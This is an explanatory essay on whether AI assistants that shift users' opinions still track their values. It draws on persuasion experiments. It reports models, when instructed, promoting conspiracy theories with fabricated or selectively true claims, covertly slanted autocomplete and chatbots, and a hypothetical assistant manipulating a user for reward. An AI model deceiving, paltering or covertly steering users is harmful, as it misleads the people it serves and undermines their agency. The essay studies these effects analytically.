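# Whether an assistant that shifts a user's views can still track that user's values

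## What tracking a user's values means when the assistant also changes their views

Developers generally want an AI assistant to act on what its user values, a goal researchers call alignment. The usual training methods treat people's preferences as fixed. Developers collect people's judgements of the assistant's answers, fit a scoring rule to those judgements, and train the assistant to score well. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that preferences change over time, and that interacting with the system can be one cause. For example, an assistant that explains a tax proposal or a medical treatment will often leave its user with a new opinion about it, and then has to act on that opinion.

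Suppose a user asks an assistant about a city's planned congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. She opposes the charge at first because she thinks it would be hard on poorer drivers, but she supports it by the end of the conversation. The assistant may have helped her see that the charge fits the values she already had, or it may have changed those values, and we can't tell which from her new view alone.

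### Views, beliefs and value weights

A view is a person's stance on a question, such as support for the charge, and it consists of beliefs and value weights. A belief is something the person takes to be true, such as that low-paid drivers would pay most of the charge, and evidence can show it to be right or wrong. A value weight is how much one consideration matters to the person relative to others, such as the burden on poorer drivers relative to cleaner air. Together, beliefs and value weights produce a preference, which is a ranking of options. Someone may rank "no charge" above "charge" because of what she expects the charge to do, or because of how much she minds those effects.

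In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend a view of this kind, on which people build their preferences out of reasons and values. On their account, a person deciding something first judges the options separately under each value at stake, then trades those judgements off against one another, and finally acts on the result. Value weights represent the second step in simplified form. Sometimes people cannot trade two values off, as when someone must choose between a free country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that people do make such trade-offs in fairly narrow decisions, and a decision about a local road charge is probably narrow enough.

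Here are two ways the user might have changed her mind. In the first, she starts out falsely believing that poorer drivers would pay most of the charge. Using the city's figures, the assistant shows her that most people who drive into the centre at busy hours are well off, and that most low-paid workers come by bus. She still cares about poorer drivers as much as before, but she has learned that the charge does not fall mainly on them.

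In the second history, nobody corrects anything, and her belief about who pays doesn't change. But the assistant keeps returning to clean air and faster buses and treats the cost to poorer drivers as a detail. By the end she cares less about that cost.

The first change is a correction, in which a person's view changes because they replace a false belief with a better supported one. The second is reshaping, in which the assistant changes how much weight a person gives to each of their values. The term is neutral, since some reshaping may be acceptable.

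Philosophers who study preference change make the same distinction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and may well drop the preference if she stops believing it. Her concern for her teeth has not changed. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that values themselves can change. Ammann considers the objection that every apparent change of values has a deeper, fixed value underneath, as when a person loses interest in a yellow box on learning that it holds no chocolates. Ammann's main argument against fixed values is that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they had never conceived of. They cannot already have had an attitude to something they had no concept of, so at least some of the attitudes they form must be new. That seems right, but it shows only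 that values can change, not how often a conversation changes them.

The two histories are also open to different criticisms. On the traditional view, which goes back to David Hume, beliefs are supposed to fit the world and desires are not, so only a belief can be criticised for fitting it poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers disagree and hold that preferences are a kind of belief, while others criticise a preference when it conflicts with a preference about preferences, as with a smoker who would rather not want to smoke. Still, the city's figures can show that the user in the first history now sees the matter more accurately, but no figures could show how much she ought to mind a burden on poorer drivers. Any objection to the second change would therefore have to rest on something other than its fit with the facts.

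### Two ways to reach agreement

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998), a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she would not have believed it had it been false, and she would still believe it in similar situations where it is true. The third condition excludes lucky guesses, because a guesser would have guessed the same thing even if it were false.

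An assistant tracks a user's values when it acts on them and would have acted differently had they been different. An assistant that recommends a congestion charge to everybody doesn't track any user's values, even though it will please the users who already favour the charge.

A user and an assistant can come to agree because the assistant learns what the user cares about and fits its advice to that, or because the user adjusts to the assistant. The second case is like a thermometer that gives off heat. If it shows 22 degrees in an 18-degree room and warms the room to 22, its reading becomes correct, and anyone who checks it only then will think it is a good thermometer.

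Machine learning researchers have a precise version of this problem in predictions that alter what they predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey in *Performative Prediction* (2023). For example, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, so it shows the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a model's error into the error it would make on people as they were before and the change in error caused by people responding to the model. A company can reduce the total through the first part, which they call learning, or through the second, which they call steering. *Performative Power* (2022) adds that a firm that can do both does at least as well, by its own measure, as one that only learns, because it can push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Low error is therefore poor evidence that a system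 has learned anything about the people it serves.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that if we judge systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish those that respect people's agency from those that get compliance by shaping what people want.

The definition of tracking requires more than agreement, but it takes care of this problem only once somebody specifies which values the assistant has to track. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020) shows how a belief that makes itself true can meet Nozick's conditions without being knowledge. In the example, a virus kills everybody except one man, who lives alone in the countryside and has not heard. He believes in God and assumes that everyone else does too. Because he is the only person left, it is true that everyone believes in God. If that were false, it would most likely be because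 he did not believe in God himself, and then he would not have assumed that others did. He therefore meets the conditions, although he plainly does not know what everyone believes. According to Barrington, Nozick saw the problem and admitted that he had only an ad hoc repair for it.

An assistant can pass in the same way if it argues for whichever side its developer has picked and always persuades the user. It appears to track the values users hold afterwards, because if a user had ended up caring more about the burden on poorer drivers, the most likely explanation would be that the assistant had argued the other side. But it doesn't track the values users started with, since people with quite different values all get the same argument. Tracking therefore requires a target that the assistant did not itself produce.

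The values a user arrives with are not always the right ones to track, because people sometimes change their values for good reasons, and an assistant that held every user to her first position would also serve users poorly. Some researchers welcome change on both sides. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a "bidirectional" alignment in which people and AI systems adapt to each other while people engage critically with the systems. Whether a user is wronged when her views move towards her assistant's depends on what moved them.

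### Which changes are legitimate, and whose preferences count

After the conversation, the user asks the assistant to write her reply to the city's public consultation on the charge. Should the reply support the charge or oppose it?

Whether the assistant influenced her in an acceptable way is a different question from which preferences it should now serve: those she had before, those she has now, or neither. In the first history, the correction was proper and the letter should support the charge, so the two answers are compatible. Cases like this one probably explain why people treat the two questions as one.

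The question of which of a user's conflicting wishes to follow can arise even when the assistant has not influenced the user illegitimately. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Nothing so far suggests that the assistant influenced her, but it is still unclear which Alice it should obey. Carroll and colleagues then change the story so that the assistant's training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging better habits. Alice ends up content, in a state that would have horrified her at the outset. This version also raises the question of whether the assistant's influence was legitimate.

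Deciding that the assistant was wrong to influence the user doesn't settle what it should do next, either. Suppose this is true in the second history, and the user now supports the charge only because of that influence. If the assistant writes the letter to oppose the charge, it overrules an adult about her own opinion after having misled her. Her earlier opposition may also have rested on mistakes. The assistant could instead follow her informed preferences, meaning what she would prefer with her present value weights and accurate beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution that deals well with changes that come from learning. They argue that when values have drifted or been transformed, the later preferences need not be any better informed than the earlier ones. In the second history, the assistant altered the value weights that this approach relies on.

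It also doesn't help for the developer to decide that the assistant always follows the user's current preferences. The letter then supports the charge in both histories, and the rule provides no way to tell whether the assistant behaved well in the earlier conversation. Training on such a rule can also create an influence incentive, which means that changing the user is part of the best way to score well on the objective.

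If the developer chooses the user's original preferences instead, the letter opposes the charge in both histories, and in the first it does so based on a belief she has given up. This is lock-in, which holds a person to the preferences she had at one moment even after she changes her mind. This rule also doesn't settle whether the assistant should have corrected her.

### Why the assistant cannot simply refuse to influence

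It is hard to see how an assistant that answers questions could leave users' opinions alone, so a developer can't easily avoid both questions by trying to build one that does. A user who asks who would pay the charge gains a new belief from the answer, and that belief may change her view of the charge. Some assistants are meant to influence users. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main thing a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot has to offer.

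Silence also has effects. If the assistant in the first history declines to discuss who pays, the user keeps a false belief that a sentence or two would have corrected, and she goes on opposing a policy that her own values favour. Whether this counts as influence depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person when her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had always done nothing, and they use this inactive system as a proxy for having no system. By that definition, an assistant that is always silent influences nobody. But a user who has already asked an assistant her question is in a different position from someone who never had one. Without the assistant, she might have looked up the city's figures or asked a neighbour who works in transport. She may also take the refusal to mean, for example, that the facts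 are in dispute when they are not.

Wording matters too. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die. An assistant that reports on the charge has to say that one resident in ten would pay it or that nine in ten would not. It can say both, but one has to come first. In *Premise three*, a later post in the same series, Ammann makes the more general point that outside forces, including AI systems, affect people's values through the information they encounter and the way they reflect on it.

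Kanwal and Tran conclude that preventing all influence is "an implausible goal" and that developers should try to govern influence instead. A more modest restraint would have the assistant answer factual questions without campaigning. This has much to recommend it, and it would rule out the crudest versions of the second history, but not all of them. The assistant there need never have argued for the charge. It might have changed the user's view with accurate remarks about air quality and bus times, while saying hardly anything about what poorer drivers would pay.

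## How conversation changes beliefs, true or false

The user in the first history changed her mind because the assistant gave her the city's figures on who drives into the centre. If the assistant had made up those figures, the conversation would have looked much the same to her. Researchers have tested both truthful and false conversations on thousands of people, mostly about conspiracy theories. On average, the false conversations were about as persuasive as the truthful ones, unless something required the model to stick to the facts.

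### How an argument with a chatbot moves a belief

In an open argument, the user knows that she and the chatbot are discussing whether something is true. (Assistants can also influence people without arguing, for example by offering slanted suggestions to someone who is writing.) She starts by saying what she believes and, usually, why. One person may oppose a congestion charge because she worries about low-paid drivers, and another because he expects the traffic to move into side streets. The writer of a leaflet has to guess which worry a reader has, but a chatbot can find the user's reasons in her message and answer them one at a time, usually with specifics such as a figure or the result of a trial in another city. If she raises a new doubt, it answers that too.

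A user is in a poor position to check a chatbot's claims during the conversation. In the first three experiments in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), the median conversation took between five and six minutes. The model made about a dozen concrete, checkable claims that bore on the participant's belief, or roughly one every 25 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to look them up. Participants wrote around 120 words in total, while the model wrote between 820 and 1,250. The user can still judge whether the claims are specific, answer her reasons and fit what she already knows, but invented claims can pass all of those checks.

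A back-and-forth conversation seems to persuade people more than the facts alone would. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared conversations about British politics with a 200-word persuasive message by the same model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Conversation moved opinions 41% further with GPT-4o and 52% further with GPT-4.5, both OpenAI models. Some of that difference may be due to length, since a conversation has room for more than 200 words.

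### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, gave a hopeful result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had failed because nobody had answered the particular evidence each believer relied on. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and a general rebuttal does not address most of it. Many psychologists had argued that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as control or certainty, in which case facts would not help much.

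The researchers asked American participants to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, along with their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). People who rated their own theory below 50 dropped out. The rest had a three-round conversation with the model. For the treatment group, the researchers gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and told it to argue against the theory. The control group talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. The researchers told both groups they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, everyone rated the sentence again.

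The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Treated participants lost about 21% of their initial belief, and 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale. A second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. Belief had not recovered when the researchers followed up with the first experiment's participants after ten days and again after two months. The conversations also reduced belief, though by less, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they understood the world.

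A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. Most of the change was therefore probably correction, since people gave up a poorly supported belief after seeing better evidence. But most participants still believed their theory at the end. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Science News in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the longings behind such beliefs remain.

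The exact numbers need some caution because *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in June 2026, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the journal evaluates them. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, gives two reasons. The screening of participants in the published analysis code did not match the screening described in the paper, and an error in merging files left stray rows in the public dataset. The researchers told *Science* that a corrected analysis matched the original results in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

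In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data on 2,094 screened participants, 748 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these, 2,044 had complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The original paper had counted 2,190 believers. The summary posted with the corrected data still gives a drop in belief of about 20% that lasts for two months. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published its own correction, so the original figures are best read as approximate.

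The main finding looks safe, though. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Overlapping teams have also found the effect with other participants and topics, as Rabb, Levontin and colleagues did in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

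### Why the conversations work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand next tested which part of the conversation matters. For *Just the facts* (2025), they ran eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants. It made little difference whether participants knew that the model aimed to change their minds, whether they had to debate it, or whether it only offered information without otherwise trying to persuade them. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

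People might also listen to a machine because it seems impartial. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they would be talking to an AI and others that they would be talking to an expert, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by about 5. The label made no detectable difference. In the "expert" group, 21% suspected an AI, but 45% later described their partner in terms that made clear they thought it was human.

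These results suggest that the counterevidence causes most of the change in belief, though who seems to be offering it probably matters too. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed on health topics despite people's perception of them as AI, which implies that the perception makes them less persuasive. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people who had reason to think a model was politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive.

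Counterevidence is also scarce just after an event. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes tests of DebunkBot, a chatbot the same researchers developed, on 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about either the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some talked to the chatbot about their theory, others read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items, and a control group discussed cats and dogs. The chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points relative to the control group, roughly five to seven times as much as the fact sheet did.

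When the chatbot had little evidence to offer, it mostly warned people against jumping to conclusions and asked them to examine their own evidence more closely. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an earlier paper on the Trump experiment alone, attributes the effect to this kind of caution as well as to factual rebuttal. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the public would never learn the truth. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

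A chatbot can weaken a belief by supplying facts or by encouraging doubt. It could also use either technique against a true belief, by supplying evidence against an accurate account or by asking users whether they had really examined it.

### Running the experiment in reverse

The 2024 paper left open whether this sort of persuasion works better for true claims than for false ones. The only hint in its data came from the roughly 1.2% of participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Arguing with the model did not significantly lower their belief, but there were so few of them that the true effect could be large in either direction.

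Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested the question directly in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. They avoided firm believers and sceptics because the two groups differ in many other ways, which would have spoiled the comparison. A check against live web sources classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for one nearly always meant promoting a falsehood.

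In the first experiment, researchers gave a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards permission to invent evidence. Belief fell by 12.1 points on average when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. In the second experiment, standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, produced almost the same result, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to.

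One participant in that second experiment thought it about as likely as not that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the idea with made-up evidence, and the participant's belief rating rose from 49 to 99.

Here are the average changes in belief for six of the set-ups, together with the share of false claims among those the model made in favour of the theory:

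| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth experiment tested the last three models, which were among the most capable systems of early 2026. All three promoted conspiracy theories effectively. The share of false claims in arguments for the theory was about twice as high for Gemini and Grok as for Claude, yet Claude raised belief the most. A higher share of false claims therefore did not guarantee more persuasion, though three models are too few to establish a general rule.

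OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. Given the same instructions, it tried to promote the theory in only about a fifth of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, but most at the time had not.

Participants didn't penalise the model for misleading them. In the first two experiments, people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model's arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against it did. They also said it gave them more new information and found it less adversarial. The last result is perhaps unsurprising, because participants had picked theories they half believed, so a model that argued in favour was partly agreeing with them.

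One result suggested that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to persuade people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it moved fewer people but more often led them to drop it.

### What limits the false version

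In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before (third row of the table).

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really do so. It often began by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory with weaker material and raised belief about 64% as much as standard GPT-4o had. The researchers offer this as a proof of concept, but someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave the instruction out.

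Correction afterwards also helped. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory was told at the end that the AI had probably misled them, and then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points and left participants about 6 points below where they had started. The participant with the chemtrails theory went from 99 to 10. However, this correction had advantages that a person misled by her own assistant does not have. It came within minutes, from a model that could see the whole earlier conversation, and the participants knew they had been deceived.

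Nobody knows whether false beliefs from a chatbot last as long as the corrections in the 2024 study did, because the researchers could not ethically leave participants believing a new conspiracy theory to find out.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which is within the range of chance, even though private belief had risen by more than 20 points on the scale. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are wary of sharing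 something that might turn out to be false. This caution is good for public debate, but anyone who looks only at posts would miss much of a misleading chatbot's effect on people's beliefs.

### Misleading people with true statements

Even when instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, and about 94% of its claims in favour of them were not rated false. The other versions of GPT-4o had not relied mainly on lies either. From each experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues selected the quarter of conversations promoting conspiracy theories that had the most accurate claims. In the two experiments without the truth instruction, those conversations still raised belief by about 11 points.

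Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. To promote the chemtrails theory, a chatbot could point out that governments have used aircraft to release particles that encourage rain, that some aircraft leave white trails that last for hours, and that officials have lied about secret programmes before. A fact-checker would find each claim correct, but the chatbot would have left out that the trails are mostly ice, an explanation that would prevent the false conclusion.

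In the second history of the congestion charge, accurate but selective remarks shifted the user's value weights. Such remarks can also leave someone with a false belief. Suppose the assistant tells her that the city offers low-paid drivers a discount but doesn't mention that hardly any of them qualify. She will probably conclude that the charge places little burden on poorer drivers, even though every statement in the conversation was true. In remarks published by The Good Men Project, David Rand, who worked on many of these experiments, said of political chatbots that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

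Replacing a false belief with a better supported one therefore takes more than accurate sentences. The overall impression has to be accurate too, and that is much harder to check. (Whether an accurate impression would be enough to make the influence acceptable is a separate matter.)

### Information and accuracy in political arguments

Facts often can't settle whether a policy is right or which candidate is better, so a change of political opinion is harder to classify as a correction. Researchers can still check the claims that produced the change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues.

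The researchers gave the models different strategies. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion.

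Claims were often less accurate when a model made more of them. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it followed the facts-and-evidence strategy and 78% when it followed others. A model that has to produce many supporting facts may run out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made somewhat more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

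Similar persuasion works in elections. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a model argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. In a comment that Nature Asia (2025) reported, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models may have more accurate information about some political matters than others, and can then spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful. This limits the truth instruction that worked well for conspiracy theories, because it depends on the model having accurate information, which is more likely for the moon landing than for the effects of a candidate's tax plan.

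*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that listeners do not filter out false claims. The researchers had AI systems compete with people, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. It also wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

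Across the groups in this study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of false claims a listener heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relation).

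Much of the effect faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. But belief in conspiracy theories stayed down for two months after debunking. This difference may arise because people keep hearing the other side of a political issue but seldom hear new arguments for their old conspiracy theory, though no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of belief change.

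### Why persuasion is poor evidence of correction

An observer who learns that the version of GPT-4o without safeguards changed someone's mind about a conspiracy theory can hardly tell from the change whether the chatbot corrected or misled that person, since arguments for and against the theory moved people by about the same amount on average. A very large change is slightly more informative. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of people moved 40 points or more towards its side, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. If both kinds of argument were equally likely beforehand, a shift that large is about 70% likely to have come from an argument against the theory.

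The user's own impression is no better a guide to accuracy. People felt they had learned something from false claims as well as true ones, and they rated the misleading version of GPT-4o slightly higher.

The symmetry depends on how the model behaves. GPT-4o with the truth instruction, and GPT-5.2 without it, were much better at moving people away from false beliefs than towards them. But an observer who trusts a change of mind for that reason is relying on what she knows about the model, and the size of the change adds little evidence. So a developer can't show that its assistant corrects users by counting how many come to agree with it. It has to compare what the assistant told them with sources outside the conversation. For the congestion charge, that would mean the city's figures, including those the assistant did not mention.

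## How slanted suggestions shift views without an open argument

A user can check an assistant's claims against the city's figures only if the assistant has made claims. An assistant can also influence people through slant, by consistently favouring one side in what it says, suggests or leaves out. Suppose the user writes her own reply to the consultation on the congestion charge, in a program that offers to finish her sentences. She types "The charge would", and the program suggests "make the air cleaner for children who walk to school". If she presses a key, those words become part of her letter. She wouldn't think to look anything up, because the program hasn't argued with her.

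Chatbots can also be slanted in which considerations they mention and how they frame them. A developer can give a chatbot an aim that it pursues over many chats without telling the user. Slanted autocomplete and slanted answers have had clear effects in experiments, but a hidden aim had almost none in an eight-week test.

### Writing with a slanted autocomplete

Researchers first noticed the effect in people's writing. *When Stereotypes GTG*, a 2024 paper on predictive text and gender bias, describes earlier work in which people's reviews leaned the same way, positive or negative, as their predictive text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) also measured people's opinions afterwards.

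Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post, on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit, about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. Hidden instructions directed the model to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad when helping the other. In early trials the model tended to go along with writers who argued firmly for the opposite side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side.

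Each version of the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in the post argued for the assistant's side. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). That is usually considered a small effect, but it came from a task that took about six minutes.

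Part of the effect on the paid participants' writing seems to have come from accepting suggestions to finish sooner. The effect was largest among people who took less than 160 seconds, but those who spent four to six minutes still showed about half as much slant. Most participants also did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole.

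Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of participants said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when it took the side they probably already favoured. That rose to 30% when it took the other side, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Only about a fifth of the people it disagreed with thought it had affected their argument.

Several of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It included two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

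In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the model's arguments before they wrote. Autocomplete moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and had a stronger effect than the list.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could see how far each person's views had shifted. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The views of participants who used the slanted autocomplete, now running on GPT-4, shifted towards the position the suggestions supported, while the control group's did not. As before, most people called the suggestions balanced and denied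 that the assistant had influenced them.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and debriefed others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a little preparation also helps when a chatbot openly tries to persuade. One possible reason for the difference is that someone who expects an argument can prepare to answer it, whereas a writer who knows her autocomplete is biased still has to decide what to do with each suggestion while thinking of her next sentence.

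### From suggestion to changed opinion

The usual explanation for these results is that the writer accepts or adapts the assistant's suggested words, which makes her text more one-sided than it would otherwise have been. She then reads her own text as a sign of what she thinks. Psychologists call this last step self-perception, in which people without a settled attitude work out what they think from how they have behaved.

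The experiments are strong evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random and the texts differed. In the follow-up, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. This group may have differed from the rest to begin with, since its members chose not to accept any suggestions. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so the group probably leaned against testing at the start, which makes its shift more striking.

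*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people handle suggestions from moment to moment, found that writers with an AI assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on evaluating and developing the assistant's. This is one reason a suggestion can matter even when the user rejects it. The user who deletes the words about children walking to school has still spent her pause thinking about clean air, when she might have been thinking about low-paid drivers.

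Nobody has yet isolated the last step, in which the text changes a person's opinion. Williams-Ceci lists three possible explanations. People may infer their attitude from what they wrote, as self-perception theory holds. They may change their attitude because they dislike the mismatch between what they wrote and what they thought, known as cognitive dissonance. Or the suggested considerations may come to mind more easily afterwards, which psychologists call biased scanning. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits biased scanning best, though the suggestions may also have changed what those people wrote in their own words. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

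The arguments in the suggestions might also have persuaded people in the ordinary way. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because arguments should persuade people gradually, whereas participants' posts were slanted from the first sentence. The weaker effect of the fixed list in the follow-up supports their doubt. However, the list and the autocomplete differed in more than who seemed to be the author. People saw the list all at once, before they began writing, and may have skimmed it. The comparison shows that the way an assistant delivers its points matters, but not that it matters because people write the points down as their own.

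### Slanted answers to people who ask for advice

A chatbot that only answers questions can influence people too. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a GPT-3.5 chatbot with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants exchanged at least three messages with it for each of two tasks.

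In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They mostly used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, while only about 6% asked for its opinion. Even so, Democrats who talked to the conservative version became more favourable to conservative policies than Democrats who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal version became less favourable to those policies.

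On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral version moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so even a chatbot that declines to take sides can shift opinions when it explains an unfamiliar policy.

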